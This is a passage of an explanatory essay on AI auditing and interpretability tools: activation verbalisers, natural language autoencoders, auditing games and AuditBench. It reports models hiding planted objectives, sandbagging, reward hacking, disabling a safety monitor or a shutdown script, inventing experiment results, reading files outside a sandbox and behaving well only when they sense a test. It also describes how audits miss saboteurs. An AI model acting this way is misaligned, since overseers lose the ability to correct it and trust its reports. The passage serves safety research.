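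Goodfire partly addresses this by having another AI system criticise the work. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) goes further with an agent that reviews the code and data of interpretability studies as well as the written report. Across 30 studies by people and AI agents, it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Such a reviewer would have noticed that Claude Code never loaded the network in four of its tasks, a failure that could not be seen from its final answers.

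People at Goodfire still check the results, and their time has become the main bottleneck. The company considers a backlog of unchecked experiments less harmful than a backlog of unreviewed software, because researchers can still work on related questions. That is true as long as nobody builds on the unchecked experiments. If a developer releases a model because of an agent's finding, leaving that finding unchecked is much more serious.

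### Letting the target model settle it

Haklay and colleagues resolved the dispute over the "previous-token" head by measuring what the head did. This suggests that, instead of using a human answer key, researchers could grade an explanation by whether its predictions about the target model are correct, as OpenAI's researchers had done with neuron labels. Singh and colleagues already do this for the statistical tools they design for AI agents. They show a language model a fitted statistical model and ask it numerical questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a certain input. They grade most of the answers against the fitted model itself, so the language model can pass without anyone understanding the fitted model.

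An agent studying a circuit could face a similar test. It would have to predict how patching a particular attention head will change the output on prompts that someone else chose. Reading the published papers would help much less, because they don't contain the results of new interventions. An agent that understood the circuit better than the papers describe it would score higher.

But an explanation that no person could follow would score just as well on the test. Haklay and colleagues could see that what the agent said about the head had merit because "attends to the previous token" is a claim people understand and know how to check. If the agent's explanation were like the forty pages of conditions in the medical-advice example, people could still count its correct predictions, but they would find it much harder to work out which situations the test had left out.

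## Models trained to put another model's internal states into words

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them in English or answers questions about them. It does this without running experiments, whereas an interpretability agent may need a dozen to explain one attention head. Someone who wants to know whether a chat assistant has recognised a safety test could ask the verbaliser instead, because the assistant might not answer honestly.

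### Questions about a list of numbers

The activations between a language model's layers are lists of numbers the same length as its word embeddings, so researchers can copy an activation from the target model and put it in place of a word's embedding in the prompt of a second model, usually a copy of the target.

An early method, Patchscopes, used the second model without further training. Barez and colleagues give the example prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the copied activation in place of the question mark. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs the word that the activation stands for. But an ordinary language model hasn't been trained with activations from its own middle layers in that position, and some of the information can be lost or distorted.

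In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, which trains the second model, the verbaliser, to answer questions about the target model's activations. In one of their examples, the target model reads an instruction to show "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and the researchers save an activation from the end of the instruction. The verbaliser receives this activation and a question about how the assistant crafts its responses, but not the instruction. Training adjusts the verbaliser's weights until it gives the expected answer, which is that the responses convey self-assured victory. Another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

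The expected answer therefore comes from the instruction, and nobody has checked what the activation contains. This shortcut is reasonable, since a model that is about to follow an instruction has to represent it somewhere. But a verbaliser could also recover the instruction's wording from the activation and answer from that wording alone. It would then score perfectly without learning to report anything the target model had inferred.

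### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks so that they could answer almost any question. They also changed how the activation enters the second model. If h is what the verbaliser has computed at the placeholder after its second layer, and v is the activation from the target model, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

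where ‖h‖ is the length of h as a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v but scales it to the length of h. With h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the verbaliser continues with (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). This lets it take in activations of very different sizes.

The training data contained about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In about 60% of the examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. These examples can be made from any text, so they need no labelled answers. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, training took ten hours on one high-end chip.

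The main tests used models with planted secrets, so the researchers knew the right answers. In one, 20 versions of a Gemma model had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another, a model followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The oracle also beat these methods on a model that had learned to assume the user's gender and to deny knowing it. It matched or exceeded the best black-box method on only two of the three secrets. That method had the model complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

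During training, the oracle never saw activations from a model with a planted secret, so these results are better evidence than a high score on more questions about instructions would be. Still, with a score of 21%, it named the wrong word about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers when it is guessing, because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

Asking an oracle to rate its confidence doesn't necessarily help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence ratings, on average, when its answers were wrong. Calculating the probability the oracle assigned to each of five fixed confidence labels worked better.

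### Answers that don't come from the activation

Suppose the target model processes a sentence about Alice, and a verbaliser correctly outputs the country she comes from. If the target model learned this fact in training, the verbaliser may have read it from the activation. But the sentence may have mentioned the country, or the verbaliser may have learned about Alice in its own training, and the output would be the same in each case.

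Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for the last two possibilities. They used questions from earlier evaluations of verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations. On Llama 3.1, the LatentQA method and the control both averaged 0.64 out of 1. On Ministral, another small model, the control averaged 0.68 and LatentQA 0.61. A verbaliser could therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about the target model.

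They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstruction, and asked it the questions. This method also averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of question. The result shows that verbalisers could work by reconstructing the text, though it doesn't prove that they do. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles may be particularly likely to work this way, because much of their training consisted of predicting nearby words.

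When Li and colleagues gave the target model and the verbaliser different information, the verbaliser often answered from its own. It could therefore describe the target as having information about Alice that only the verbaliser had.

A good control therefore needs an answer that is in the target model but not in the text or the verbaliser. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, which included details such as their favourite foods. The target model then read only "My name is Maria Silva", and an oracle trained on the original model, which had not seen the biographies, had to name her favourite food. On this test, the oracles for the open models averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles evidently got some information from the activations, but the fine-tuned models answered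 over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

The verbaliser can also guess from the question itself. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system in which one model turns the activation into text without seeing any question, so it can't fit the text to the question, and another model answers from that text alone. But the text is a reconstruction of the input, so this design doesn't separate what the target model computed from what was already in its input.

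The order of the options can affect an oracle's answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then asked again with the two words swapped. They averaged the results to cancel any bias toward the word that came last.

The opposite mistake, leaving out something that is there, is harder to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports on oracles that had learned not to name a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", even though a linear probe (a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations) could still find the word inside them. An auditor who read only the oracles' answers would have concluded that the target model was not using the word.

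### Rebuilding the activation from its description

All this training depends on questions with known answers, but researchers know little about what an activation contains. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the existing method but predicts that the largest gains will come from better training tasks that need no labelled answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a task of this kind. One model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried most of the information. The researchers train both models together to reduce the error, and report the result as the fraction of variance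 explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and rebuilding from the descriptions gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The researchers' systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20 to 40% of the variation.

The reconstructor can use descriptions that aren't in good English, or in English at all. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, because the two networks had developed a code that people couldn't read.

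To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's English summaries of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a penalty then keeps the descriptions close to that style during the rest of training. The summaries are guesses, though, because the prompt asks Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

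Readable text could still contain a hidden code, for example in the order of the points or the choice of synonyms. The researchers therefore paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions can still contain false statements. They often mention things that aren't in the text, such as a particular source when the passage was only about Korean historical records in general. Claims were right more often when they concerned a passage's theme rather than its details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so reconstruction quality is a poor test of whether any single sentence is true. The rate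 of false claims stayed roughly flat as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) improved.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which people can read for themselves. An auditor needs claims about what the model was thinking, and there is nothing to compare those with.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests an intermediate case. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B English essays by writers with nine different native languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. They tried 32 wordings of this and similar questions. For almost all of them, the model was more accurate when it saw descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it saw the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model would not or could not report from the text. The verbaliser could have worked out some of that information, though, since it began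 as a copy of the same model.

A stronger test is to edit the description and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit and carrots. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

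Another experiment answers the objection that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. Opus was asked for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no number, so the description had captured something that the choice depended on. The behaviour itself was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

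### No gain on ordinary behaviour

An AI agent can read a verbaliser's output as easily as a person can. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, gives an auditing agent an oracle's answers as one of its tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions helped agents discover a planted objective, though most behaviour that people want explained was not planted.

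*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verbalisers help AI agents investigate behaviour that arises naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a short program with a function randomNum(max, min), which adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max − 1. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

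The researchers collected 1,294 claims that a certain edit to the prompt would change how often Gemma showed a certain behaviour. They had run every edit, so they knew which claims were true. An agent then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult an activation oracle, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, or the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder, up to five times per claim.

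Each score below is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the agent could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With activation descriptions | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
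| With sparse autoencoder features | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's. More calls, more tokens per call and a night of automatic prompt tuning made no difference.

The agents did use the tools, and the activation descriptions sometimes misled them. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The activation descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent reading them wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. The agent that saw only the conversation noticed where the name came from and got the answer right. In other cases, the descriptions corrected a wrong guess, and the gains and losses roughly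 cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. A judge model found an explicit statement of this for only 3 of 479 true claims. This probably explains the contrast with the planted secrets. A secret word stands out because it doesn't appear in the prompt, but the cause of Gemma's mistake did appear there, and the agent needed to know that it was the cause.

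The result also casts some doubt on the verbalisers' best-known successes. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply, which led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The right one was among the first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts. The activation descriptions may still have saved time by making one guess look more likely than the rest, but they weren't needed to come up with that guess.

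Karvonen and colleagues admit that predicting the effect of an edit is an artificial task, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Verbalisers would be most valuable for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. But if they add nothing on tasks where people can check their answers, there is little reason to trust them on questions like these.

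### A readable sentence from an unread network

The output of a verbaliser looks like the easiest form of interpretability for humans to understand so far, because it is written in ordinary sentences that need no training to read. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero learned ideas they could not name, and a list of 3,200 neuron labels is more than anyone can take in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained something close to "this feels like a constructed scenario" from Opus 4.6 during a test in which the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, although the model's own written reasoning never mentioned a test.

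However, the verbaliser's sentence comes from a network with billions of weights that nobody has interpreted, so the reader has to trust that it is about the target model. People can check a neuron's label against the passages that activate the neuron, but they can check the verbaliser's sentence only against the list of numbers it was generated from.

The same problem arises with any AI helper whose work people can't follow, but translating internal states into words adds a particular risk. A linear probe can do little more than add up what is in the activation, but a verbaliser can reason, so it can produce a sensible thought that the target model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name this as the most worrying possibility. It would also be the hardest error to spot, because a more capable verbaliser would invent more plausible thoughts.

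One response is to show that the descriptions change when they should. For the blackmail test and others, the researchers counted how often the descriptions mentioned being evaluated. The count was higher on tests than in most real use, and it fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, though not that any particular description is accurate. In the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

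Researchers can also examine the verbaliser with simpler tools. For example, they used a probe to find the unspoken word inside an oracle, though this method requires knowing which word to look for.

### Models that explain themselves

If the verbaliser is a copy of the target model, a natural step is to drop the copy and ask the target directly why it did something. This limiting case is also the most convenient, because anyone can do it in an ordinary chat window without access to the activations.

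Barez and colleagues describe several ways a model's explanation of its own answer can fail. Models confabulate, producing a coherent explanation unrelated to what they computed. They learned to explain from text in which people explain themselves, so a model that has memorised an answer may present a derivation it never performed. Their explanations also depend on the wording of the question and tend to confirm whatever the questioner suggests. A sufficiently capable model might deliberately misreport its reasons.

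Karvonen and colleagues observed an extreme version of the first two problems. They gave models a question with a hint, such as the user's opinion, and asked whether the answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not that was true, while a much larger Qwen model almost always answered no.

Training improved Qwen3-8B's ability to recognise when the user's opinion had changed its answer. After training on tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour, none involving this kind of hint, it recognised 82% of such cases and gave a false alarm in 9% of the others. To test whether this was self-knowledge, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on the same claims about Qwen, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour on new claims just as well as Qwen did. Reversing the roles gave the same result. The models had apparently learned how Qwen and Llama behave as any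 outside observer could, without using their own internal states. Other researchers, using the same pair of models on a narrower task, found that a small model does have an advantage in explaining itself, so it is still unclear whether models can learn this kind of self-knowledge.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour, but they misled stronger models because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

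For these reasons, Barez and colleagues treat a self-report as a hypothesis and recommend four checks. The most important is intervention. If a self-report attributes the model's answer to a certain fact or feature, researchers should change or remove that fact or feature and see whether the answer changes. If Gemma's self-report had attributed its wrong range to careless arithmetic, renaming the inputs would have shown that this explanation was wrong, because the mistake nearly vanished even though the arithmetic stayed the same. Researchers should also compare the report with the results of other methods (such as probes), repeat the question in different words, and measure whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

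The same checks would suit a verbaliser, and the edited couplet is an example of the first check. But they work only on a report that names a cause. When a model, or a verbaliser reading its activations, reports no hidden objective, researchers have nothing to remove or change. Barez and colleagues conclude that a self-report can never establish that a model has no hidden objective.

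## Human teams and AI agents search for a planted objective

An auditor's report that a model has no hidden objective is weak evidence unless the auditor's methods have a record of finding such objectives when they exist. To build that record, researchers need models that certainly have hidden objectives, and the simplest way to get such models is to train them. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue an objective that the model won't admit to. A second team, which doesn't know the objective, tries to discover it, and the first team checks the answer.

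### Dogs, cats and rifles

The idea is older than chat assistants. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a game that Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI used to measure its progress. One researcher alters an image classifier so that, for example, it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives the altered network and has to work out what the first one did, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong.

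Olah saw the game as practice for a check before release. If developers look inside a finished model and find that it has learned something dangerous, they can discard it and train another, which Hubinger compares to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. The game tests whether the tools reveal such problems reliably or only by luck. Even in 2019, the proposed check depended on the model not trying to deceive the tools.

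Olah also expected human auditors to reach a limit. He thought networks become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, because their concepts get crisper, and then harder again as their concepts become alien to people. Hubinger suspected that this later difficulty arises only when a human does the interpreting, and that an overseer with enough AI assistance might still be able to understand the networks. Nobody could test this at the time, but people and AI agents have since played the same auditing game.

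### Three teams out of four

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game of this kind that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran on a language model in 2025. The planted objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades a model during training without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal the objective. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four human teams found it.

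The rules had changed since Olah's version. One technique that Marks and colleagues introduced has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because that message may reveal what the model has learned not to say as an assistant. This requires no access to weights or activations. A team that wins this way has found the objective from the model's output, which the original rules were meant to prevent.

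In another 2025 game, however, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately performed below their ability, and auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify them.

Four teams are also too few to estimate the chance of winning precisely. If every team had the same chance, three wins out of four would be compatible with anything from about 20% to 99%. Players can't repeat the game to provide more data once they have learned the answer.

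### Agents take the same test

Researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent that audited the model built by Marks and colleagues. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run, it suspected after using the tools that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then questioned the model and confirmed this.

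A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Agents tended to pick a hypothesis early and spend the rest of the investigation on it. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had other agents combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

That is a large gain, but a simple calculation suggests it could have been larger. If runs succeed independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

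1 − 0.87ⁿ

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. So if "many" means more than four, either the runs were making the same mistakes as each other, or some agent found the right answer and the combining layer failed to pick it out.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. A feature is evidence about the model as it is now, whereas a training document is evidence of what someone tried to teach it. An agent that finds a revealing document can name the objective without learning anything about the model's internals, much as Bob diagnosed the image classifier from its training pictures.

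Comparing the agents' 42% with the human teams' three out of four doesn't show that people are better auditors. Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, which gave them an advantage. The agents also failed in ways that people usually don't, such as losing track of what they had already learned during a long investigation.

A second Anthropic agent looked for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did this by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

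### A tool can contain the answer and still not help

These experiments used very few models, and a tool that works on one planted objective might fail on another. *AuditBench* has 56 models, and most of the work uses versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation, and others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain settings. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations that display it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one of which worked better.

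The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After a fixed amount of investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The auditor made 16 attempts at every model with each tool, for a total of 896 trials per tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an agent could put "flatters the user" on every list and be right about some of the models without any evidence.

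| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A version of the model pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries written by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Replies that the auditor begins and the model continues, in bulk | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the model, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Plain text continued by the model, in bulk | 58.0% |

The three best tools all work without examining the model's internals. In each, a second AI system writes a varied set of inputs, runs them all, and gives the agent the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques gave it no advantage over plain chat.

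Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped with some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. When that training was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

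In one case, access to a model's internals helped the agent decide what to ask about. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one such model, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features about governance and criticism of government suggested a topic, and it then found the bias by asking questions. It succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two text-only bulk tools.

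The researchers had tuned their tools using a quick test of whether their output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on that test but did not help the agent, a problem *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because agents left tools unused or followed false leads. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have had the model continue plain text, it never did so. A model pushed towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that had read another auditor's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents that had only chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

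The agent sometimes failed even when it had the relevant evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was closely related to this behaviour, but the agent asked some general questions about puzzles and code and moved on. In another case, the agent reported flattery even though the summaries clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued.

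These tools had worked by the standards of earlier sections, because the feature's label and the summaries were accurate. But a small agent didn't see what they implied. *AuditBench* has no human players, so it doesn't show whether a person would have made the connection from the same feature. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### What the human auditor did

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person and an agent together. Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors, so a model with the goal of harming the company would have many chances to do so. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing. One was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and, as its repair,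 switched off the monitor's ability to detect anything.

An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and a written report. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified them all correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

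The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also found clear evidence against the other two, and had almost always flagged it correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations at once.

An average can hide a saboteur that misbehaves only rarely. If it gets the worst possible score, 10, in 20 of 2,000 conversations and a 1 in the rest, its average is 1.09. A clumsy but harmless model that scores 1.2 in every conversation has a worse average. The harmless models in this game were rather erratic, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that all three saboteurs would have stood out beside an ordinary released Claude.

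Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The researchers conclude that an audit of this kind still needs a human, and the evidence from this game supports them. But he didn't need special human insight or knowledge of how the models worked inside. A second agent told to read the worst conversations and ignore the averages might well have caught them too.

### Reading a new model's thoughts before release

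Companies also run such investigations on new models, where nobody knows the answer as the organisers of a game do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes an investigation of the model's internals that AI systems carried out almost end to end.

Monitoring software picked out conversations in which the model, usually an early version, had done something concerning. An investigator built on Claude read each one with the help of a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English, and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then sorted these findings into patterns of behaviour, which people reviewed.

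In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and offered two strategies. It reported that in its runs the second one "wins decisively", but it had no way to run code. According to the descriptions of its activations at that point, it was inventing the experiment. In another conversation, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had come to depend on it, and behaved well throughout. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

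Anyone can tell that the claim about the game is false by noticing that the model couldn't run code. The description also bears on whether the model lied, knowing its result was invented, or was merely confused, and developers would probably want to treat those faults differently. However, the verbaliser may have inferred on its own that there had been no runs, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention altering the activation to check.

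Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to a significant problem. The people who reviewed the patterns were three steps removed from the activations, because one network had put the activations into words and Claude had then chosen which words mattered and sorted its choices into groups. The two saboteurs had escaped notice at the same kind of summarising step. Anthropic's wider assessment had other safeguards, including experts who read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

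Another complication is that the investigator and its target were both Claude models. A reader of Anthropic's 2025 post on LessWrong asked whether a misaligned model would report the same misalignment in its successor, and suggested having models with planted behaviours audit their own copies. In a related test described in the system card, Mythos 5.1 marked transcripts of bad behaviour slightly more leniently when researchers said that a Claude had written them. The difference was only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so it would rarely change a verdict, but the test measured ordinary favouritism and didn't involve a model with something to hide.

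### Naming an objective without explaining it

An agent passes *AuditBench* by writing down a description of the model's behaviour, such as "argues against AI regulation". Neither the agent nor anyone else has to know which parts of Llama produce the argument, how the model recognises a piece of legislation, or why it doesn't argue against other kinds of regulation.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind think this is a reasonable standard. They argue that researchers should validate interpretability work on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would persuade the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues cite the game run by Marks and colleagues as an example and regard it as a test of understanding, since the players have to find out what is going on inside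 a model. More generally, they accept any prediction that could have turned out false. Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic" interpretability.

The team came to this view after disappointing results. In 2024 it improved how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but the researchers couldn't tell how useful a somewhat smaller error was. They learned more when they used the autoencoders for a specific task. For instance, they had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

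Their favourite example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. It turned out that the model was good at recognising tests and behaved itself when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations (a) on two contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference, in some strength k, from its activations (h) as it worked:

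v = a(first prompt) − a(second prompt)

h′ = h − k × v

When the researchers weakened the model's sense of being tested in this way, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, but knowing that this direction had something to do with being tested was enough to fix the test.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour well without examining its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was working through a list of maths problems, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected instead that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and that it was unclear which took priority. They added a sentence giving the shutdown priority, and the model then always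 complied.

Whether naming a model's objective is enough depends on what the developer wants to do next. It is enough for Olah's mulligan, because a developer who learns that a model sabotages its work can refuse to release it without knowing how the sabotage comes about. But to declare a model safe, the developer would have to know that there was nothing else to find, and correctly naming one objective is no evidence of that. Even the models in *AuditBench* have faults that nobody planted, left over from the original Llama, and an agent that reports one of these may be right about the model but still be scored as wrong.

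### Objectives that nobody planted

Nanda and colleagues describe an obvious weakness in their pragmatic approach. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score well on a badly chosen test but miss any model that lies more carefully. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a reply that broadly supports their approach, argues that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh rejects the compromise and argues that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

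That choice seems too stark, since the Gemini experiment both changed a metric and explained the model's behaviour. The worry about drift is harder to dismiss for auditing games, because a planted objective differs from an unplanned one in ways that could matter a great deal. Someone wrote the planted objective down before training the model to have it, so it can certainly be stated in a sentence. It also comes from brief extra training on a single theme. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations, which an objective that developed gradually throughout training might not do. Nanda's team is wary for similar reasons, and holds research on specially constructed models to a higher standard because its results may be oddities of those models.

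The results of *AuditBench* support this caution. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. If a change of training method can halve an auditor's success rate, its record on planted objectives is weak evidence of how it would do on an unplanned one.

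Accidental faults could also be easier to find than planted ones. The researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas most models with accidental faults have not been trained to hide them. Gemini, for example, explained in its visible reasoning why it resisted shutdown. But internal tools have so far done poorly on ordinary behaviour. Verbalisers helped agents find a planted objective but added nothing on the unplanned behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied.

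Similarly, in 2026 outside evaluators noticed several real incidents that Anthropic's own evaluations had missed, including one in which a version of Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment where it was supposed to be working. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

Accidents of this kind could make better test cases than planted objectives. While training the same model, Anthropic found that some practice tasks had accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that related cheating had spread to tasks it hadn't practised on. The company found the cause and removed the faulty tasks from future training. The guessing habit is much like the objective that Marks and colleagues planted, except that it arose by mistake. Researchers could give that version of the model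 to an agent that has no information about the episode and see whether it finds the habit. A collection of such cases would still be biased towards easy ones, since it could include only faults that somebody had already found.

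## Mathematical explanations that are checked without being understood

Finding one hidden objective doesn't rule out others, but a proof might, because it can cover every possible input. A computer can also check a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. Some researchers therefore want an explanation of a model to be a mathematical object that a program uses, whether or not anyone understands it.

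### Proving that a small model finds the largest number

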